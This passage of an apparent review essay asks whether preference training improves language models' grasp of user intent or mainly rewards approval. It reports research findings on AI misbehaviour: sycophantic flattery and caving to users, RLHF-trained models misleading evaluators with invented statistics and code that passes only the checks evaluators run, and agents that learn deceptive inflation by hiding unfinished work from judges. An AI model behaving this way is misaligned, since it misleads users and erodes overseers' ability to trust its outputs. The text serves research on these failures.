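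*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that *LIMA* and URIAL also don't show how much of alignment is superficial, only that superficial methods can achieve some of what it does. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that scores in mathematics, coding and instruction following kept rising with the number of fine-tuning examples, following a power law. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

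Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague word "superficial" with a quantity. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $T$ for the task and $\delta$ for the target score. $P$ is a program that may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The complexity $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. Nobody can compute this minimum exactly, so the researchers report the shortest programs they found.

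Pretraining raised the best score researchers could reach with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, from 26.6% to 68.5%, but reaching the higher score took a program of about three megabytes. After post-training, increasing the program size beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, while post-training greatly reduces the size of the program needed to reach it.

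This more careful version of the hypothesis gives later training more credit. In SmolLM3, a smaller model, post-training also raised the best instruction-following score from 49.6% to 70.5%, although the post-training data included the training examples for this task. Prompts like URIAL's brought only modest gains. The experiments treat SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning as one step, and IFEval tests explicit instructions, so the results don't show at which stage a model learns to infer unstated ones.

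### Inferring and committing

A model can also make an inference without stating it. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) found a clear case in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, which compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B-Chat with human participants. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs, irony and hints, but scored well below them on faux pas, which are remarks that offend because the speaker doesn't know something.

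In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. Researchers asked GPT-4 whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear. When they asked instead whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time.

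A model that always chose "didn't know" would also have scored perfectly, so the researchers wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that the speaker did know, or neither. GPT-4's answers changed with the version. It expressed uncertainty in 42 of 90 responses to the neutral stories, compared with 6 and 17 for the other two versions.

Rewording the question added no facts to the story, so GPT-4 must have been able to work out what Lisa probably knew. The new wording changed whether it committed to that conclusion. Someone who had used only the original question would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 didn't understand, and researchers could make the same mistake with a base model that infers the right meaning but doesn't answer in the expected form.

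Still, the new question also included the two possibilities to weigh. A user who writes "Can you shorten this?" doesn't list the possible readings, and a model that can compare two readings when asked may not do so unprompted. GPT-4's original answer also may not have been a failure, since Lisa might have known about the curtains and been rude.

Strachan and colleagues suggest that measures to reduce hallucinations, including training, may have made GPT-4 reluctant to commit. But they tested no base model, so they couldn't tell when the reluctance arose or whether preference training caused it. Llama-2-70B-Chat had also been through RLHF, yet it never expressed uncertainty in the three-version test. It beat people on the original faux pas test, apparently because it tended to assume that the speaker didn't know. It responded in much the same way to neutral stories and to stories in which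 the speaker probably did know. All these models date from 2023, and the questions concern characters in stories, not the user's own wishes.

### What changes inside the model

Research on mathematical reasoning offers an analogy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, counting a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made correct solutions more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning. However, a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues,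 which also checked the intermediate steps, reported that such training does expand reasoning.

Preference training might work similarly on intentions. Suppose a base model gives the user with the meeting a good summary on 5% of attempts. The probability of at least one good summary in 64 attempts would be $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or about 96%. Training could therefore raise the success rate on a single attempt to 95% without teaching the model to write anything new.

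But the analogy doesn't extend to inferring what a user wants. A model that picked at random between a summary and a shorter contract would almost certainly produce both within 64 attempts, without inferring anything about the user. Repeated attempts can show whether a model is able to write the right document, but not whether it can tell which document a particular user wants. Better evidence would be that the model's choice changes with the clues the user gives.

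In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how preference training changes a model's internal computation. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a shared internal state, which the model uses to predict the next token. The researchers switched off one component at a time and measured whether the preferred answer became more or less likely relative to an alternative. In one task, the preferred answer followed a supplied text that conflicted with what the model had learned in pretraining. On 283 of 300 questions, Llama-3-8B already had some components that raised the preferred answer's relative likelihood and others that lowered it before preference training.

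DPO raised the share of replies containing the preferred answer from 59% to 89%. The average effect of eight of the 32 attention layers switched direction, but 11 still worked against the preferred answer afterwards. Small adjustments to the model's internal state, without changing its weights, raised the share to about 82%, although some versions rarely or never gave the answer in the exact form required. These results fit the idea that preference training helps existing computation determine the output, but they also show that a change in expression can involve considerable internal reorganisation. However, the starting models had already been through SFT or similar training, and none of the tasks required inferring what a user wanted.

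### Whether the difference matters to users

In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook, Lambert objects to treating style as trivial. He argues that style is bound up with the information it conveys and is part of what people value in a reply. His example compares answers from the SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 3 to a question about RLHF. The two answers gave similar information, but the DPO version's was longer and had headings and numbered points. For someone with ten minutes before a meeting, a summary that puts the notice period and the price at the top may be much more useful than one with the same facts that makes them hard to find. But extra length could also make the summary worse for that reader.

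Another, simpler reply is that users benefit from a model's understanding only when it shows in its output. If a base model has inferred that the user needs a summary but writes another clause, the user is no better off than if it had understood nothing. For someone choosing an assistant, it hardly matters which stage of training produced the understanding.

Where this understanding comes from matters more to developers. If a pretrained model can already infer what users want, a better prompt or a small amount of training may bring out that ability. If it can't, developers need data that teaches it, and polishing replies will only hide the problem.

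If this view is right, a well-prompted base model should infer users' intentions about as well as its preference-trained version. A fair test would tell the base model that it is answering a user, but give it no examples that resolve the same kind of ambiguity. It would then change a clue, such as the meeting, and measure how much each model's choice of reply changed. Testing the SFT checkpoint too would show whether any advantage over the base model appeared before preference training. The view would be hard to defend if the clue affected the preference-trained model's replies but not the SFT model's, nor the base model's under any reasonable prompt.

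## The case that preference training rewards approval, not understanding

Critics doubt that preference training pushes a model towards the replies users want, an assumption shared by those who credit it for the model's understanding of users and those who credit pretraining. The reward depends on judges, who can only go by what they notice and believe. If something other than meeting the user's need also wins approval, and the model can produce it more easily, training will make the model produce more of it.

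Suppose the user with the meeting in ten minutes could get either of two summaries of the contract. The plain one gives the correct notice period, thirty days, and flags the liability clause as hard to interpret. The polished one has neat headings and a confident tone, but gives the notice period as sixty days. A judge can see within seconds which one looks better, but has to read the contract to find the mistake. If one judge in five reads it and picks the plain summary, and the rest prefer the polished one 80% of the time, the polished summary wins 64% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.58. If the SFT model wrote each summary half of the time, then with β at 0.1 the ideal model writes about 315 polished summaries for every plain one.

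The KL penalty makes it easier for training to spread a feature that is common in the SFT model's replies than one that is rare. If a share $p$ of those replies have some feature, a model whose replies all have it incurs a penalty of at least $\beta \log(1/p)$. When half of the SFT model's summaries are polished, the minimum penalty for polishing all of them is about 0.7β. When one in a hundred is free of errors, the minimum penalty for making them all accurate is about 4.6β. So if polish and accuracy would raise approval by the same amount, the training objective favours polish.

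Agreeing with the user can be just as easy. If the user says the notice period is sixty days, the model can accept this without checking the contract, which will satisfy any judge who believes the user. Judges may also prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question, even when the request is ambiguous.

### Agreement in five assistants

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad test of this argument in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They examined five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on four kinds of task.

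The assistants gave more favourable feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it, and less favourable feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. They also wrongly admitted mistakes when challenged. Claude 1.3 did so on 98% of questions after the researchers responded to its correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure". This reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Assistants that could name the author of a famous poem also often accepted a user's claim that someone else wrote it.

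These tests showed that sycophancy was widespread, but not what caused it, because all five assistants had already been through training on human feedback. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then predicted the human judge's choice from those labels:

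$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they have the same amount, and $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward built from named features.

A short list of features predicted 71.3% of judges' choices on new pairs, about the same as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. This weakens the optimistic argument that a reward model must estimate users' intentions to predict judges' choices. Even so, labelling some of the features, including truthfulness, took considerable judgement.

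Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply judges preferred. Judges also favored truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues optimised replies against the reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 2, both with reinforcement learning and by generating many replies and keeping the highest-scoring one. Stronger optimisation increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others. The researchers then gave the same reward model an added conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, and it selected more truthful replies. The reward model could evidently distinguish these replies, but by default it gave truthfulness too little weight.

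A sycophantic model may be quite good at inferring what users think. The feature for matching the user's beliefs included beliefs the user had only implied, and a model can't deliberately match those without working them out. Preference training could therefore make a model better at inferring what the user would like to hear without improving its judgement of whether the user needs a summary or a shorter contract.

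### Judges with three minutes

In the contract example, an inaccurate answer can win approval because few judges check the facts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real judges and ordinary training.

The study used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program, and ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

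For the questions, the researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to human judgements of that task, and another with a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two models. They had too little human data for the programs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how the evaluators checked code.

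| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain their errors, at least for the programs, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests.

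The replies became harder to check after RLHF. Before it, the model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, or invented evidence that was obviously irrelevant. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its programs also became less readable. One passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

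The version trained on Chatbot Arena preferences is the most relevant to commercial assistants, since nobody designed that reward to be exploitable. The programming result is less direct because its reward didn't come from preferences. The questions were also explicit, so the experiment can't show whether RLHF made the model worse at inferring intentions. It does show that a rise in approval can be a poor sign that users are getting what they asked for. Three minutes is a short time to check an answer against a long passage, but the user with the contract doesn't have much longer.

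### Judges who see only part of the work

More time doesn't help a judge who can't see what the model did. This matters more as models search the web, run programs and edit files for users. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what models learn from RLHF in this situation.

Let $s$ be everything that happened, $G(s)$ its true value, and $O(s)$ the part that the judge observed. The judge forms a belief $B$ about what might have produced those observations and rates them by their expected value:

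$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim B(\cdot \mid O(s))}\big[G(s')\big]$$

RLHF then maximises the average of $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ instead of the average of $G$.

In one of their examples, an AI agent has installed Python and can try to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. The attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5 and failure −1. The judge sees only a log, which by default records errors but not successes. The agent can also turn on a detailed log, but the judge dislikes reading it, so success is then worth only 4. If NumPy doesn't appear in the default log, either the installation succeeded or the agent never tried.

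A trusting judge puts the probability of a successful installation at 0.9 when the log is silent, and a suspicious judge puts it at 0.1. The agent's choices then have these values:

| Agent's choice | True value | Value to the trusting judge | Value to the suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
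| Don't install | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The true value of installing with the default log is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, the best of the three. But the trusting judge values a silent log at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the agent can guarantee a silent log by doing nothing. RLHF therefore teaches it not to install NumPy. With the suspicious judge, RLHF teaches the agent to use the detailed log, which lowers the true value by half a point only to show the judge that the agent did the work. The learned policy switches from one to the other when the judge's trust reaches 0.3.

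Lang and colleagues call the trusting judge's case deceptive inflation and the suspicious judge's case overjustification. Neither term implies intent on the agent's part. Lang and colleagues proved that if what happened fully determines what the judge sees, and the policies that score best under RLHF differ from the truly best ones, then the policy RLHF produces must show at least one of these faults. The same reasoning applies to DPO.

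A judge who hasn't read the contract is in much the same position. A trusting one will like a summary that looks complete even if it omits the last four pages, while a suspicious one will want a citation for every clause, which doesn't help a reader who has only ten minutes.

Developers could in principle correct for what judges can't see. When Lang and colleagues gave the training procedure an accurate description of the judge's beliefs, the agent learned the best policy in both NumPy cases. The procedure failed in one version of another example, where the judge's choices were compatible with more than one set of values. But these judges were simulated, and nobody knows real judges' beliefs so exactly.

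### The GPT-4o update

The judges so far have been strangers to the user. Users know what they meant, but an episode at OpenAI in 2025 suggests that having them rate the replies they receive isn't enough to make training reward understanding.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version on 28 April.

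In its first explanation, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said that it uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, but that in this update it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, it said, the model's replies were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

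A user who gives a thumbs-up knows better than any hired labeler whether the model understood the request. But the user gives it right after reading the reply, before acting on its advice or finding its mistakes. Someone angry with a colleague may well enjoy being told the anger is justified, then send an email and regret it a day later. When asked in general terms, people don't seem to want this kind of validation. In an international survey cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), they mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI.

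The episode is weaker evidence about causes than a controlled experiment. Willison (2025), citing OpenAI's second post, notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had five major updates after its launch, and outsiders can't rerun this update without the user feedback. The episode does show that a leading developer could release a model with a marked fault of this kind and recognise the fault only after the public had started using the model.

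In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its core training techniques and system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It also noted that no single default could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week.

### How a small bias grows

In Sharma and colleagues' data, agreeing with the user had only a small effect on whether a reply was preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how optimisation can turn a bias in preference data into a much larger change in behaviour.

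Suppose a user mistakenly states that the notice period is sixty days. Let $p$ be the probability that the SFT model agrees, and let $\bar r_{\mathrm{agree}}$ and $\bar r_{\mathrm{correct}}$ be the average rewards of its replies that agree with the user and of those that correct the user. When the KL penalty is strong, so that β is large, the ideal model changes the probability of agreeing by approximately

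$$\frac{1}{\beta}\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\mathrm{agree}} - \bar r_{\mathrm{correct}}\big)$$

This is the covariance between agreement and reward, divided by β. Training therefore makes the model more sycophantic if replies that agree with the user score higher on average than replies that correct them, and less sycophantic if they score lower.

Suppose there are only two possible replies, agreeing with the user and correcting them, and that the SFT model agrees 20% of the time. Suppose also that agreeing scores half a point higher. With β at 1, the approximation gives a rise of eight points, to 28%, and the exact figure for the ideal model is 29%. With β at 0.1, the ideal model agrees 97% of the time. If correcting the user scored half a point higher instead, training with β at 0.1 would almost eliminate agreement. This may be why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy rise and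 others fall.

Much therefore depends on which reply scores higher in practice. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports a more moderate pattern in three preference datasets, including Chatbot Arena and the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

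That last finding matters because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. Some of the preference for agreement in earlier studies may have been a preference for correct answers. Sharma and colleagues partly guarded against this by including truthfulness among their features, but they relied on GPT-4 to assess it.

### Sycophancy before preference training

The most direct reply to the critics is that models are already sycophantic when preference training begins. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at successive checkpoints of three open model families.

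The researchers used three benchmarks to measure sycophancy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues against it. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or natural language processing research. ELEPHANT measures how often a model giving personal advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's framing. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

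| Benchmark and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval: SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval: Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval: Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez: SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez: Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez: Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
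| ELEPHANT: SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT: Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT: Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. On average, the score rose by about a quarter of a point. SFT had far larger effects, raising scores by 27 to 35 points on ELEPHANT and lowering them by 8 to 18 on SycEval. These results count against the view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy.

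Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. In each model's internal state, they found a direction they could adjust to make its answers more or less sycophantic, and they measured how strongly each dataset activated that direction. In all three model families, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were SFT datasets. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove those datasets caused the sycophancy.

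Still, preferences may have had an indirect influence, since Olmo 3 could have learned sycophancy from the SFT examples that GPT models wrote. The largest late increase in the table, nearly 12 points for Olmo 3 on opinions, came in the final stage, which rewarded checkable answers but also used a language model's judgments. If these open recipes relied mainly on AI judges, we can't tell from them what happens when a company trains on its users' thumbs-up ratings.

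Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that studies disagree partly because they count how often answers change. An answer can change because the model gives the user's claim a lot of weight or because it had little confidence in its own answer. Yao and colleagues therefore measure the model's lead, the log of the ratio between its probability for its own answer and its probability for the user's. The push is the amount by which the user's claim reduces that lead. The model adopts the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

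If a model gives thirty days a probability of 80% and sixty days 20%, its lead is about 1.4, and a push of 2 changes its answer. If training moves those probabilities to 99% and 1%, the lead becomes 4.6 and the same push no longer changes the answer, even though the model gives the user's opinion exactly as much weight as before. A model can therefore change its answers less often, and look less deferential, only because it has become more confident.

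Across 13 checkpoints from five model lineages, Yao and colleagues found that deferring to claims in the prompt and giving way in conversation had different origins. Every base model already deferred to such claims, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable source's. But when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answers, while every later checkpoint gave way more often than its base model did. Two of the later checkpoints had been through only SFT, so in those lineages the tendency to give way had appeared before preference training.

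This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that base models gave in more than their successors. But the simulated users in that study later offered justifications and citations, so the base models may have been deferring to claims in the text, a behaviour Yao and colleagues also observed. Yao and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Blank and colleagues, in which giving in to similar challenges increased mainly during preference training.

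A study of polite speech likewise gives the starting model a large role. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, the test situations require someone to comment on, say, a friend's cake that deserves one star out of five. The language model chooses among eight phrases, such as "not amazing", and the researchers work out which goals best explain its choices:

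$$U = \omega_{\mathrm{inf}} U_{\mathrm{inf}} + \omega_{\mathrm{soc}} U_{\mathrm{soc}} + \omega_{\mathrm{pre}} U_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The three terms stand for being informative, making the listener feel good, and conveying how the speaker balances those two goals. The weights ω show how much each matters.

The researchers followed two models through preference training with two methods and two feedback datasets. They expected one dataset to favour informativeness and the other, which emphasises harmlessness, to favour kindness. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The outcome appeared to depend more on the starting model than on the feedback or the method. However, the starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the study can't show whether their differences came from pretraining or from later stages.

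### Changing what earns approval

If the direction of the effect depends on which replies score higher, developers can reduce sycophancy by changing the scores. Wen and colleagues offer some evidence for this. When they trained models on whether answers were actually correct, accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. Imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore probably caused the problem.

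Shapira and colleagues propose a smaller correction, a penalty on agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the two-reply example, subtracting half a point from the agreeing reply's score would keep the agreement rate at 20%. The penalty would have to apply only when the user is wrong, or it would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

Both remedies work only if someone knows the correct answer. Anyone can look up a notice period in the contract. "Can you shorten this?" is harder to check, because only the user knows which shorter version would help, and even the user may not know whether the summary helped until the meeting is over. A developer would learn more by asking the user after the meeting than by counting a thumbs-up when the summary appears.

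## Whether inference of intent improves between training stages

The three views predict different results for a model's successive checkpoints. If preference training teaches models what people mean, the DPO checkpoint should interpret people correctly more often than the SFT checkpoint it was trained from. If the ability comes from pretraining, a well-prompted base model should do about as well as either checkpoint. If preference training mostly rewards approval, judges should prefer the DPO checkpoint's answers even though it interprets people no better than the SFT checkpoint does.

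To tell better inference of intent from better writing, researchers need all the checkpoints of one model and a test on which good writing doesn't raise the score, and they have rarely had both.

### Yes-or-no questions

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested whether models grasp implicatures in short exchanges. In one, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan responds "I have to work". The researchers ended one copy of the text with "which means no" and another with "which means yes". The model got the item right if

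$$p_\theta(x_{\text{no}}) > p_\theta(x_{\text{yes}})$$

which means that it gave the text a higher probability when it ended with the correct word. This method is fair to base models, because estimating the probability of a text is what pretraining taught them to do. It also leaves no room for style, since the model writes nothing. (GPT-4 and ChatGPT had to answer yes or no in words, because the researchers had no access to their probabilities.)

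Ruis and colleagues tested four groups of models on 600 exchanges, each in six wordings. The first group consisted of base models, and the second of a model fine-tuned on conversations. The other two had been through instruction tuning, which is SFT on tasks phrased as instructions. One of these was trained with a single annotator-written instruction for each dataset, and the other with a separate instruction for every example, which the researchers call example-level tuning. Twenty people answered the same questions and averaged 86.2% correct.

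The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained no solved examples, one, or five. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Kind of training | None | One | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B) | Base | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere (52B) | Base | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| BlenderBot (2.7B) | Conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | One instruction per dataset | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
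| Cohere command (52B) | Example-level | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
| text-davinci-001 | Example-level | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4 | Example-level | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

Models with example-level tuning did best, except for Cohere's command model when its prompt contained no examples. GPT-4 reached the human average of 86.5% when the prompt also demonstrated step-by-step reasoning. Ruis and colleagues concluded that example-level tuning is important for understanding implied meaning, and suggested that the variety of the tasks might explain why.

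Format probably accounts for part of the base models' deficit. Five solved examples raised GPT-3's score by 11 points and cut the lead of text-davinci-001, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, from about 15 points to six. GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned what people imply from so few examples. But two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, gained almost as much from the examples and stayed about 11 points ahead of GPT-3, so format can't explain the whole deficit.

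The study can't show what preference training contributed. OpenAI hadn't published how it trained the models behind its paid interface, and its method differed from the one Ouyang and colleagues described, so outsiders couldn't tell which of these models had been through RLHF, or at what point. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they had no controlled comparison. The two Cohere models come closest, because Cohere fine-tuned its command model from the base model in the table. The command model outscored the base model by about ten points with one example or five, but by only 1.7 points without examples, which is less than its scores typically varied between wordings. The researchers say the two models differed only in instruction tuning, so the comparison is useful evidence about instruction tuning but not about preference training.

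A good score on this test also doesn't guarantee a sensible reply. The paper opens with a user who wants to find their phone and asks, "Have you seen my phone?" The model answers that yes, it has seen it. According to a footnote, the reply came from text-davinci-002, which got 70.6% of the implicatures right without any examples. The test also has no "unclear" option, so a model gets no credit for noticing ambiguity. Ruis and colleagues deliberately kept exchanges that other researchers had discarded as ambiguous, and found that some of the human "errors" were on items with more than one reasonable interpretation.

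*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* includes a rerun of this experiment on newer base models, without solved examples. The OLMo 2 base models scored 71.7% at 7 billion parameters, 70.5% at 13 billion and 75.5% at 32 billion. Even a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.8%, six points more than GPT-3, which is nearly 300 times larger. Newer base models had caught up with text-davinci-001 but remained more than ten points below people.

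This supports the view that understanding comes from pretraining. Much of the advantage that Ruis and colleagues attributed to instruction tuning was an advantage over the base models of 2022. Some caution is needed because the exchanges have been public since 2020, so the newer models may have been trained on them and their answers. "Base model" also doesn't mean quite what it did for GPT-3, since pretraining may now include instruction data, as it does for Olmo 3.

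The rerun covered only base models, although the researchers used the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 in their main experiment. Running the same 600 exchanges on those checkpoints would have shown directly whether either stage makes a model better at working out what Juan means.

### Explaining a choice of words

The main experiment in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* is the most direct attempt so far to track this kind of understanding through training. It uses a dataset called ALTPRAG, which is built around what linguists call alternatives, or different ways of saying roughly the same thing. In one item, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The reply could be "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the first is candid and the second is a joke that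 assumes some familiarity. The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and say when or why someone might prefer it to the other.

GPT-4o wrote the replies and reference explanations for scenarios taken from two earlier benchmarks. Three of the researchers, all with undergraduate training in pragmatics, checked the 1,298 items. They kept an item only if all three agreed that both replies suited the conversation and that the explanations were accurate, which left 650. Each of these was used twice, with the two replies swapped the second time so that the model being tested had to explain the other one, for a total of 1,300 items.

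The researchers tested 22 models. Eighteen were the base, SFT and DPO versions of six models, and the other four were Qwen3 base models. For every model, they put Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt before the question, so a base model was less likely to lose only because it failed to express what it had inferred.

GPT-4.1 scored each explanation from 1 to 10 for how well it captured the reference explanation, and also compared explanations from different checkpoints of the same model. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6, while DPO models generally scored 8 or more. These averages exclude answers that GPT-4.1 considered nonsense, which were more common among base models, so they probably overstate the base models' performance slightly.

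The direct comparisons came out as follows. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons won by the later checkpoint.

| Model | SFT against base | DPO against SFT | DPO against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1 | 80.2 | 89.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 72.4 | 76.9 | 90.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.2 | 92.3 | 85.8 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 67.6 | 55.3 | 80.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 73.7 | 68.0 | 83.6 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 61.3 | 90.4 | 89.0 |

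The DPO checkpoint beat the SFT checkpoint in all six models, and in four of them its margin was wider than SFT's margin over the base model. DPO's win rate varied widely. It was 55.3% in OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion at a time, and 92.3% in the largest OLMo 2 model.

The paper reports improvement from base to SFT to DPO across model families and sizes, but the largest OLMo 2 model is an exception. Its base version beat its SFT version 56.7% of the time. If these comparisons measure understanding, SFT made this model slightly worse at it, and DPO more than made up the loss. It's at least as plausible that SFT changed how the model wrote its explanations in a way that made GPT-4.1 less likely to choose them.

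GPT-4.1 also classified how each winning explanation was better. The most common category was going beyond the literal meaning to identify the speaker's goal. After DPO, GPT-4.1 more often chose awareness of roles, relationships and social norms. The researchers conclude that SFT mainly improves the inference of a speaker's intention and that DPO adds sensitivity to social context. However, GPT-4.1 chose the category in the same response as the winner, so the categories are its reasons for a preference, not a separate measurement of the models' abilities.

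### What the judge rewards

Taken at face value, these results strongly favour the optimistic view. Whether they should be taken that way depends on why one explanation is judged better than another.

One difficulty is that GPT-4.1 compared each explanation with a reference labeled "golden" in its instructions. GPT-4o wrote these references, and the researchers checked them. Another explanation could be just as perceptive while making different points, so the test rewards models for explaining a remark the way GPT-4o would.

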